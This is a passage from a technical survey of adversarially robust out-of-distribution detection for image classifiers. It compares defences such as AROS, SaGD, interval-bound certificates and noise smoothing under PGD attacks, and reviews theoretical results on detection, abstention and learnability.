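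Mirzaei and Mathis compared these defences with their own, AROS, using 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and targeted each detector's familiarity score, lowering it for familiar images and raising it for novel ones. The table gives AUROCs for the difficult task of telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 familiar, clean | CIFAR-10 familiar, attacked | CIFAR-100 familiar, clean | CIFAR-100 familiar, attacked |
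|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.942 | 0.016 | 0.875 | 0.020 |
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.436 | 0.013 |
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.575 | 0.121 |
| RODEO | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.615 | 0.290 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.743 | 0.670 |

ATOM had the best clean AUROC of the five and almost no resistance to the attack, which fits Hu and Pang's success against it with generated faces. AROS was far ahead on this task but not on every task. With scenes from the LSUN collection as the novel images and CIFAR-10 as the familiar ones, RODEO went from 0.990 to 0.851 under attack and AROS from 0.906 to 0.824. (The paper's averages over all test sets are less reliable. On two of the sets, ALOE and ATD have exactly the same figures whether CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is the familiar data, which looks like a copying error.)

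Another defence is purification, which tries to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the detector, often by partly regenerating the image with a diffusion model. If that model was trained only on familiar images, it tends to turn novel images into familiar ones. Mirzaei and Mathis tested a detector of this type on the first task in the table and got an AUROC of 0.610 without an attack and 0.490 with one.

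### Features that return to a resting point

AROS tries to make small changes in an input's features die out. It passes the features through a neural ODE, a layer that lets them evolve for a fixed time according to a learned differential equation:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

A point where $h(z) = 0$ is an equilibrium, since features there don't move. It is asymptotically stable if features that start nearby stay nearby and eventually converge to it. For the one-dimensional equation $dz/dt = -z$, any displacement from zero shrinks to $e^{-t}$ times its original size after time $t$. AROS runs its equation for a time of 5, which in this simple case would reduce a displacement to 0.7% of its original size.

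With many features, an equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of $h$ has a negative real part. A sufficient condition is that each diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Mirzaei and Mathis add penalties to the training loss to push the network towards this condition.

AROS places the ODE layer after an image classifier already trained on attacked familiar images. The method fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and draws fake outliers from its low-density regions, so it needs no outlier photographs. The ODE layer and a final two-way classifier then learn to send familiar features and fake outliers to separate equilibria. For CIFAR-10, the three stages took 30 hours on a workstation graphics card.

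The penalties encourage stability at the training points but don't guarantee it, and they don't specify how far an attack may move the features before they leave the stable region, so they don't amount to a certificate. Stability can also help an attacker. If a change to a novel image moves its features into the region that flows towards the familiar equilibrium, the ODE layer carries them on to that equilibrium.

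AROS depends heavily on the classifier before the ODE layer. When Mirzaei and Mathis trained that classifier only on unaltered images, the clean AUROC rose slightly, from 0.882 to 0.901, but the attacked AUROC fell from 0.801 to 0.567. Replacing the stability loss with an ordinary one gave an attacked AUROC of only 0.176. Even the full version misclassifies 45% of one group under attack when the threshold is set to get 95% of the other group right.

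### Blocked gradients

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can also look robust merely because it makes the gradients uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a provably stable neural ODE block and put it in an image classifier trained only on unaltered images. The classifier got 94% of CIFAR-10 test images right, and 71% after 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). PGD at this budget usually reduces an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero.

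They then changed the solver, the procedure that computes the equation's solution numerically. The first network used an adaptive solver, which adjusts its step size as it runs. Networks with fixed step sizes had similar accuracy on clean images, but their accuracy under the same attack was 0%. The stability theorem is about the equation and holds for any solver, so it can't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues concluded that the adaptive solver's changing step sizes disturb the gradients that PGD relies on. The first network still failed against an attack with a different objective and against SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs and so doesn't need to differentiate through the solver.

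Some evidence suggests that the same thing does not explain AROS's results. Mirzaei and Mathis also used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and the AUROC fell only to 0.789. They also tested AROS on adversarial images computed on other models. At a budget of 16/255, the AUROC was 0.823 to 0.847 under these transferred attacks and 0.703 under PGD with full access to AROS. If AROS's gradients were useless, one might expect the transferred images to lower the AUROC more than PGD did. But transferred attacks are often weak, so this is only modest evidence in AROS's favour.

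The strongest attack they tried on AROS, Adaptive AutoAttack, reduced its AUROC to 0.764. This is a general-purpose attack, not one designed for AROS, and "adaptive" refers to how it adjusts its starting points and the amount of computation it uses on each image. The PGD attack is adaptive in the basic sense that it targets the detection score, which is the right quantity to attack. A better test of the ODE layer would replace an adaptive solver with a fixed-step one when computing gradients, or attack the detection score with SPSA.

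### An AUROC that rises under attack

Li, Chang and Chen's defence, SaGD (sharpness-aware geometric defence), has higher figures than AROS. It trains on attacked familiar images and needs no outliers. The detector's score is the distance from an input's features to one of its nearest neighbours in the training set. During training, each update first moves the network's weights a small distance in the direction that increases the loss most, then adjusts the original weights to lower the loss at that worse point:

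$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \rho} L(\theta + \delta)$$

SaGD's features lie on curved surfaces, so the actual method uses a version of this for curved spaces. The aim is to find weights where the loss is flat instead of sharp, because training on attacked images tends to produce a rugged loss that is hard to minimise. Here $\delta$ changes the weights, not the image, and flatness in the weights doesn't by itself limit how far an attacker can move the score by changing pixels.

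The table gives average AUROCs over six sets of novel images, with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 familiar, clean | CIFAR-10 familiar, attacked | CIFAR-100 familiar, clean | CIFAR-100 familiar, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.882 | 0.726 | 0.793 | 0.785 |
| ATD | 0.942 | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.662 |
| SaGD | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.873 | 0.881 |

On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC is higher with the attack than without it. A competent attack on the detector can't have this effect, since the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Li, Chang and Chen took their attacks from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers, and describe no attack on the nearest-neighbour distance. The attacks probably changed the predicted class but had little effect on the detector's score.

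A variant of SaGD trained against FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the class, shows this even more clearly. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.613 on clean images and 0.911 under PGD. The results for ATOM suggest the same. Its attacked AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.726 here and 0.016 in Mirzaei and Mathis's test, with the same attack budget. The two tests used different novel images, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

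They also ran a stronger version of PGD for 1,000 steps, which left an AUROC of 0.945 on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack, which left 0.930. But more steps don't help much if the attack has the wrong target. These tests can't establish that SaGD is more robust than its predecessors, though it may well be. The sharpness term seems to matter less than the attacked training images. Removing the term raised the average false acceptance rate from 27.7% to 32.4%, while removing the attacks from training raised it to 73.4%.

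### Interval bounds

All these results are limited because a search that finds no successful attack doesn't prove that none exists. A certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can succeed. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) obtains one by computing an interval for every number the network computes, which contains every value that number could take if the attacker changed the input within the budget.

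For a weighted sum, the largest possible value combines the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. If the inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the sums $Wx + b$ have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero.

Take a novel input $(0.5, 0.3)$ with a budget of 0.1, so $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. A small layer has the two units

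$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$$

and the gap between the cat and dog logits is $2h_1 + 2h_2 - 1$.

| Quantity | Value without attack | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| $h_2$ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Logit gap | 0 | −0.8 to 0.8 |

A gap of 0.8 in either direction gives a confidence of 0.69. A detector with a threshold of 0.75 will therefore flag this input whatever the attacker does within the budget. The proof requires no search and takes little more computation than running the network.

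The bound is looser than it needs to be. $h_1$ reaches 0.4 only when $x_2$ is 0.2, and $h_2$ reaches 0.5 only when $x_2$ is 0.4, so both can't happen at once. Within this budget $h_1 + h_2$ is always $2x_1 - 0.5$, so the true range of the gap is only −0.4 to 0.4, and confidence never exceeds 0.60. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector would still flag every version of the input, but the interval bound would be too loose to prove it.

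This slack builds up from layer to layer, and for an ordinary deep network the final interval is far too wide to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore minimise the bound itself during training. Their objective resembles ACET's but uses the interval bound on an outlier's confidence instead of the confidence that PGD finds. The interval bound is never below the true maximum, which PGD can underestimate by missing the worst image. Some training outliers look so much like familiar images that a guarantee around them would harm the classifier, so the method can apply the bound to only the easier ones in each batch.

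They reported useful guarantees without much loss of accuracy. Two years later, the same three researchers were more critical of this method in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, where they call it hard to train and say it significantly limits accuracy. They also broke two published defences with better adapted attacks. Their new method, ProoD, keeps a normal classifier and trains a separate small network to estimate the probability $d(x)$ that an input is familiar. The final probability of class $k$ is

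$$\hat p_k(x) = d(x)\, p_k(x) + \frac{1 - d(x)}{K}$$

Only the small network, which outputs $d$, needs interval bounds. Even if an attacker makes the large classifier assign probability 1 to one of the $K$ classes, the confidence can't exceed $d + (1-d)/K$. With ten classes and a proof that $d$ stays below 0.2 for every perturbation within the attack budget, confidence stays below 0.28.

ProoD provides protection near certain novel inputs and also deals with overconfidence far from the training data. The small network's last layer has only negative weights, and its ReLU features are never negative, so larger features can only lower $d$. Under a mild condition, $d$ tends to 0 and confidence to $1/K$ as an input moves outwards along a ray.

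### What a certificate covers

An interval certificate covers one novel image and every image that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ at each pixel. For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein used an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, in both papers. The certificate doesn't extend to changes of up to 8/255, to a rotation that changes many pixels by more than $\epsilon$, or to a different novel image. It puts an upper bound on the model's confidence on novel images, which doesn't stop an attacker from causing false alarms by lowering its confidence on familiar ones.

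When an altered image arrives, the defender doesn't know which original it came from, so they can't look up that original's certificate. Researchers instead compute bounds for a collection of novel images and report the AUROC that would remain if every image reached its bound. This guarantees performance on randomly chosen novel images that an attacker then alters slightly, but an attacker who can also choose the image will look for one with a poor bound.

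Some certificates do apply to the image that arrives, but they are for detecting adversarial examples rather than novel images. Suppose the gap between any two logits can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ has changed a familiar image's predicted class. The new class trailed the original class before the attack, so it can lead by at most $L\epsilon$ afterwards. A detector that refuses every input whose top two logits are within $L\epsilon$ of each other therefore refuses every such adversarial example. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives a guarantee of this type for changes of limited Euclidean length, but with some false alarms. The paper contrasts it with an earlier approach in which every flagged input is certain to be adversarial but some adversarial inputs are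 missed. Neither guarantee covers an unattacked novel image with a large logit gap.

A detector can also become useless while its guarantee still holds. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests an attack on a detector with a certified limit on its false alarm rate. The attack moves each novel input's features part of the way towards those of the nearest familiar example.

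| Share of the distance moved | Average false alarm rate | Share of novel inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The certificate held at every strength, and false alarms became slightly rarer. But anyone trying to catch novel inputs would have lost almost all protection, because the certificate did not cover those inputs.

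### Scores from noisy copies

Smoothing starts from the idea that an attack relies on a precise pattern of changes, which added noise may disrupt. Stoica and colleagues apply it to existing detectors with a method called ROSS, which requires no retraining. ROSS makes 25 copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and computes an ordinary familiarity score for every copy. It then takes the median $m$ of these scores and their spread $\sigma_m$, the median distance from $m$. The final score is

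$$s_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(s_{95}, m) + \max(0, m - s_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_m}\right)$$

where $s_{95}$ is the median score that 95% of familiar validation images exceed, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Inputs with a median above $s_{95}$ get a bonus, which is larger if their scores are stable. Suppose $s_{95}$ is 0.60 and two inputs both have a median of 0.70. With a spread of 0.01 the final score is 1.20, and with a spread of 0.05 it is 0.80. An input with a median of 0.50 scores 0.50 whatever its spread. Stoica and colleagues restrict the bonus in this way because some very unfamiliar images have low scores that are also stable.

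The formula prevents the spread from affecting the verdict at any threshold up to $s_{95}$, because an input whose median is below $s_{95}$ keeps that median as its score, and one whose median is above $s_{95}$ still scores above it. ROSS should therefore perform almost exactly like the median alone at the common setting that accepts 95% of familiar images. With the GEN score, which measures how unevenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes, their false acceptance rates differed by less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, ROSS lowered the rate from 53.8% to 45.8%, which is possible only if the threshold on the test images was above the $s_{95}$ from the validation images.

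Stoica and colleagues contrast ROSS with ODIN, which changes each input to raise its score, and PRO, which changes it to lower the score. They argue that ODIN and PRO should each withstand only attacks that push the score in the same direction as the detector does. The table gives AUROCs at a budget of 4/255.

| Score | CIFAR-10, familiar lowered | CIFAR-10, novel raised | CIFAR-100, familiar lowered | CIFAR-100, novel raised |
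|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| ODIN | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| GEN | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| PRO with GEN | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| ROSS with GEN | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The evidence for this asymmetry is mixed. On CIFAR-100, ODIN did better than plain confidence against one attack and worse against the other, but on CIFAR-10 it hardly differed from confidence against either. (The paper's text swaps ODIN's two CIFAR-100 figures. The values used here come from its results table, and only they fit the explanation.) PRO improved GEN about equally in both directions on CIFAR-10 at this budget. At 8/255 it helped more in one direction, raising GEN's result from 0.26 to 0.56 when the attack lowered familiar scores but only from 0.04 to 0.11 when the attack raised novel ones. ROSS's results were nearly equal in both directions on both datasets.

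The amount of noise controls the trade-off between performance on clean images and performance under attack. These AUROCs are for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, under attacks that raise the scores of novel images.

| Noise | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

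On CIFAR-100, the AUROC of ROSS with GEN fell from about 0.70 on clean images to 0.44, below chance, under attacks at 8/255. These attacks changed only one group of images at a time, which is easier to withstand than the attack on both groups in Mirzaei and Mathis's test.

### Attacking a smoothed score

The attacks in these tables followed the gradient of the underlying score, such as GEN, and not that of ROSS. But an attacker can find a useful gradient for ROSS too, because a median of 25 differentiable scores has one almost everywhere, namely the gradient of the middle copy's score. So Stoica and colleagues are wrong to infer from ROSS's gradient-free computation that it inherently resists gradient attacks. An attacker can get a smoother direction by maximising the average score over many noisy copies, just as attackers average over camera conditions to make a change that still works when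 photographed. For thresholds up to $s_{95}$ the attacker can ignore the spread, since raising the median is enough.

Stoica and colleagues tried an attack of this type on CIFAR-10, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the attack on the underlying score, leaving the AUROC about 3 percentage points higher. Their reasonable explanation is that gradients averaged over a few noisy copies are themselves noisy, while the underlying score gives a precise direction. They also report that black-box attacks within 8/255 couldn't reliably degrade ROSS.

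Still, an adaptive attack that does worse than a non-adaptive one may be a poor attack, as Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the dropout detector was. The obvious next test of ROSS would average over hundreds of noisy copies at every step and start from several points, including the images that the attack on the underlying score produces. Until someone runs that test, the published AUROCs are best read as upper limits on ROSS's robustness.

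Smoothing can also provide certificates, but not useful ones for attacks of the size considered here. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) bounds how far the median of the noisy scores can move when an attacker shifts the input by a Euclidean length $\ell$. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the new median must lie between the $\Phi(-\ell/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\ell/\sigma)$ quantiles of the original noisy scores, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With ROSS's noise of 0.1, a shift of length 0.05 keeps the median between the 31st and 69th percentiles. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives a shift of length 0.87, or 8.7 standard deviations, so the bound allows the median to move almost anywhere in the range of the scores.

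## What theory says about rejecting arbitrary inputs

An opponent who can submit any input can exceed the perturbation budgets that certificates assume. Some theorems about this case show that reliable detection is impossible. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can limit both its errors and its needless abstentions, even when an opponent who knows its method picks every input. These results are compatible because they differ in what the learner sees and in what they count as an error.

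### No score detects every kind of novelty

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every familiarity score, even one computed with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution, does no better than chance on some novel distribution. The only condition is that different familiar inputs can share a score.

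The proof constructs a novel distribution in which each score occurs exactly as often as in the familiar data but comes from different inputs. The detector classifies inputs by score alone, so at every threshold it flags novel and familiar inputs at the same rate, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose the familiar data form a round Gaussian cloud in a plane and the score is the density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Moving every point along its circle around the centre to the diagonal, so that (3, 4) becomes (3.54, 3.54), turns the cloud into a line without changing any score.

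This example is less alarming than the theorem sounds, because each point on the diagonal, taken alone, is one that the original cloud could easily have produced. Only the collection is strange, so there is no good reason for a detector that judges one input at a time to flag any of them. The danger comes from harmful inputs that get the same scores as familiar ones, which attackers search for in an evasion attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify which novel distributions a detector should catch.

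If the familiar distribution could never produce the novel inputs, its exact density would separate the two groups perfectly, but an estimate of the density can still fail completely. For example, there might be a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 novel ones, and a model that wrongly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the novel ones. Each novel image then has a probability of 0.000001 and each familiar image only 0.00000099, so the model has an AUROC of 0 as a novelty detector. Yet it generates a familiar image 99 times in 100, and its average log-probability on familiar images is off by just 0.01.

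### Learning from familiar data alone

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether enough training data could solve the problem. It defines novelty detection as learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the amount of familiar data grows. The same algorithm must do this for every permitted pair of familiar and novel distributions, whatever share of later inputs is novel.

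The first obstacle is overlap between familiar and novel inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are half type A and half type B, while novel inputs are half type B and half type C. The detector should accept A and reject C, but the better choice for B is to accept it when novel inputs are rare and reject it when they are common. The lowest possible error rate is 5% whether novel inputs make up 10% or 90% of the total, but a detector that always treats B the same way will have an error rate of 45% in one of the two cases. Collecting more familiar data doesn't help, because it gives no information about how common novel inputs will be.

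Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition. If $\alpha$ is the share of novel inputs and $R$ the error rate of a detector $h$, then learning is possible only if

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The condition requires that detectors exist that do nearly as well as possible on familiar and novel inputs at the same time. In the example, the left side is 0.05 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and the right side is 0, so the condition fails.

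Learning can fail even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. Suppose a learner has seen a million different numbers between 0 and 1. The familiar inputs could be every number in that range, or only $10^{15}$ particular numbers scattered at random, with another $10^{15}$ novel numbers scattered among them. A million draws from the scattered familiar set would contain a repeat only about once in 2,000 attempts, so they look just like draws from the whole range. A learner that rightly accepts the whole range in the first case will therefore accept nearly every novel input in the second. Even with more data, a larger scattered set would mislead it in the same way.

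Fang and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem of this type for classes of detectors with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed the requirement of a finite VC dimension and let the learning algorithm determine when it has enough data. Learning remained impossible, which disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues, but it often becomes possible with further assumptions.

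| Assumption | Sample size fixed in advance | Learner decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel regions don't overlap | impossible | impossible |
| A gap wider than τ separates them | possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size | possible |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size | possible |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | impossible in two or more dimensions | impossible in two or more dimensions |
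| The same, and the familiar data have a density | impossible | possible |

If a gap of known width τ separates familiar inputs from novel ones, the learner can accept every input within τ of a training input and flag everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rare once the training data cover the familiar region, which can take an enormous amount of data. Covering a unit cube with cells 0.1 wide takes 10 cells in one dimension and $10^{3072}$ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Real images fill only a small part of that cube, which is presumably why distance-based detectors work. The gap is also an assumption about the novel inputs, and an opponent who picks them can violate it.

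Fang and colleagues show that when training data and novel data do not overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn to separate them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but with $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, a guarantee in the limit of infinite data has little practical value. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) adapt the theory to the usual evaluation metrics and again prove impossibility theorems. They also note that some of the conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice.

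### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that detection is still hard when the goal is only to catch small changes to familiar inputs. A detector here is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for a familiar input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or refuses to answer.

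From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it refuses, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

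Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat x$. The search in step 2 always finds an input the detector accepts, because the detector accepts $x$ and $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. The search may find another input $x'$ instead, but $x'$ is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives $x'$ is correct.

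In a one-dimensional example, a cat is at 0 and a dog is at 10. The detector labels inputs below 2 "cat" and inputs above 8 "dog", and rejects everything in between, so it is robust at distance 8 for both. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds only inputs labelled "cat", and classifies it correctly. If the attacker could move the cat to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and find both labels. The construction therefore works only up to half the detector's robust distance. The same argument in coding theory shows that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

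The second step makes the classifier impractical. If each value in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 4/255, there are about $10^{2931}$ images to search, and a gradient search could miss the ones the detector accepts. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector for a task that has no fast, robust classifier. Proofs that robust classification takes too much computation don't carry over to detection either. But any limit that applies to all classifiers, however slow, does carry over, with the distance doubled. This includes lower bounds on the amount of training data needed, because the construction uses no data beyond what the detector used.

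Tramèr argues that a lack of data rather than computation seems to limit robust classifiers. Training on attacked images already produces classifiers that label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but this robustness doesn't generalise to new images. If slow classifiers have no great advantage, a detector that implies an extraordinarily robust one is suspicious. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best known at the time. One detector's reported results implied 75% accuracy under changes of Euclidean length 1.45, while the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the 12 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

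Certified defences, whose figures can't be inflated by weak attacks, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. A converse theorem also turns a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$, so the option to refuse roughly doubles the budget a defence can withstand. (The check needs error rates at a threshold, so it can't be applied to defences that report only an AUROC.)

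The reduction covers familiar inputs that an attacker has altered. It doesn't directly cover an aeroplane picture altered to pass as a cat, because a classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label for an aeroplane.

### Seeing the whole batch before abstaining

Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner abstain, and let it see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to do so. The learner first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled inputs. The opponent, who knows $h$, the training data and the correct labelling rule, then replaces any number of $n$ genuine test inputs with arbitrary ones. Finally, the learner chooses the region in which it will use $h$, and abstains elsewhere.

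The learner needs both advantages. If it must always answer, it will make errors on inputs unlike anything in its training data. If it fixes its region in advance, it will fail when the opponent finds one input inside the region that it gets wrong and fills the batch with copies of that input. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) builds on this work and also describes the unlabelled inputs as provably necessary.

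Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for classifiers that agree with $h$ on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs. Suppose a machine runs safely at settings in some unknown interval. In training, settings 4 to 7 were safe, while 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10 were not. The learner chooses an $h$ that fits these data by classifying settings from 3.5 to 7.9 as safe, but the machine is really safe only from 3.8 to 7.2. The opponent submits a batch of ten inputs containing four copies of 7.5, which $h$ wrongly classifies as safe, and the honest inputs 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 9.5.

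In the first round, Rejectron searches for the interval $c$ that maximises

$$\text{disagreement with } h \text{ on the test inputs} \; - \; (n+1) \times \text{disagreement on the training inputs}$$

where each disagreement is a share of the inputs. One training disagreement costs 11/10, more than any number of test disagreements can gain, so $c$ must fit the training data perfectly. The interval from 4 to 7 does, and it disagrees with $h$ on all four copies of 7.5, for a score of 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.25, that is too much, so Rejectron abstains wherever the two intervals disagree: from 3.5 to just below 4, and from just above 7 to 7.9. In the second round, no interval that fits the training data disagrees with $h$ on the remaining inputs, and the algorithm stops. It has rejected all four attacks and no honest inputs.

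The error bound holds because the correct rule is among the rivals. If $h$ were wrong on more than the tolerated share of accepted test inputs, the correct rule would score too high for the algorithm to stop. The bound on needless abstentions holds because Rejectron never rejects a training input, and non-adversarial test inputs come from the same distribution. Each round rejects more than the tolerated share of the batch, so there are few rounds. This keeps the rejected region simple enough that Rejectron also rarely rejects new inputs from the training distribution.

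For a class of VC dimension $d$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, neither the share of errors in the batch nor the share of honest inputs rejected exceeds

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. With $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 7.6% for 10,000 inputs and 0.9% for a million. With a VC dimension $d$ of 1,000, the limit is 20% for a million inputs. The ten inputs in the example are far too few for any guarantee. Large neural networks often have a VC dimension above the number of training inputs, and then the limit exceeds 100%. For some classes, a better algorithm can't do much about this, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can beat $\sqrt{d/n}$ by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

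The limit is weak protection for a safety gate because it applies to the average over a batch. If the opponent had sent only two copies of 7.5 and eight honest inputs, the score would have been 0.2, and Rejectron would have accepted both copies. A 7.6% limit allows about 760 errors in 10,000 inputs, and an opponent may need just one. The gate also has to wait for the whole batch, which is fine for a daily review of uploaded images but not for a car that must decide immediately whether to brake.

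*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) also uses unlabelled test inputs, but to certify a classifier for the whole test distribution. The learner runs a test on the training and test inputs. If they pass, the classifier provably has a low error rate on the test distribution, and inputs from an unchanged distribution must pass. This approach leads to provably efficient algorithms, whereas Rejectron assumes a procedure that can find the best classifier in its class for any dataset. But the test accepts or rejects all the inputs together, so an opponent who contaminates part of a batch may get the whole batch rejected.

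### Abstaining in sequence

Many gates must decide on each input as it arrives. If an opponent picks every input and the learner must always answer, even simple rules become unlearnable. For example, if inputs above some unknown threshold are unsafe, the opponent can keep choosing inputs in the range where the learner is still unsure and force an error almost every time.

Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty study a middle case in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). Inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an opponent can replace any of them. After each round, the learner receives the correct label. Abstaining counts as an error only if the input was not replaced. If the learner knows the fixed distribution, it can keep its total errors low for any class with a finite VC dimension.

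In the unknown-boundary example, suppose honest inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At first the boundary could be anywhere, so the uncertain range has length 1. When an input falls in this range, the learner gives the answer that, if correct, would leave the larger part of the range uncertain. If the answer is wrong, only the smaller part remains uncertain, so each error at least halves the range. After at most ten errors, the range is shorter than 0.001, and the learner then abstains on every input inside it. It makes no more wrong predictions, however the opponent chooses the inputs, and abstains needlessly on fewer than one honest input in 1,000.

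*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) estimates the uncertainty from sampled inputs instead. As long as much is still uncertain, its learner abstains on an input if neither possible label would reduce its measure of uncertainty by more than a tenth. The learner would learn little from such an input even if it predicted the label wrongly.

These guarantees require someone to supply the correct label each time. An agent can get these labels by asking a mentor, but a gate doesn't learn from mistakes that nobody notices.

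### Detecting an attack or answering correctly anyway

A defence could also try to give the right answer to an attacked input without recognising the attack. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares this approach, called mitigation, with detection. In detection, the trained model must be right on every input that the defender doesn't flag. In mitigation, the defender can replace the model's answer, and the new answer must be right unless the defender flags the input.

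Any classification task that allows defence by detection also allows defence by mitigation, and vice versa. A detector already counts as a mitigator that keeps the model's answers. A mitigator can be turned into a detector by flagging every input on which its answer differs from the model's. Only one label is correct, so a disagreement means that at least one of the two answers is wrong. Unlike Tramèr's conversion, this one is fast and needs no perturbation budget, because a mitigator can still flag inputs, whereas Tramèr's classifier has to label all of them.

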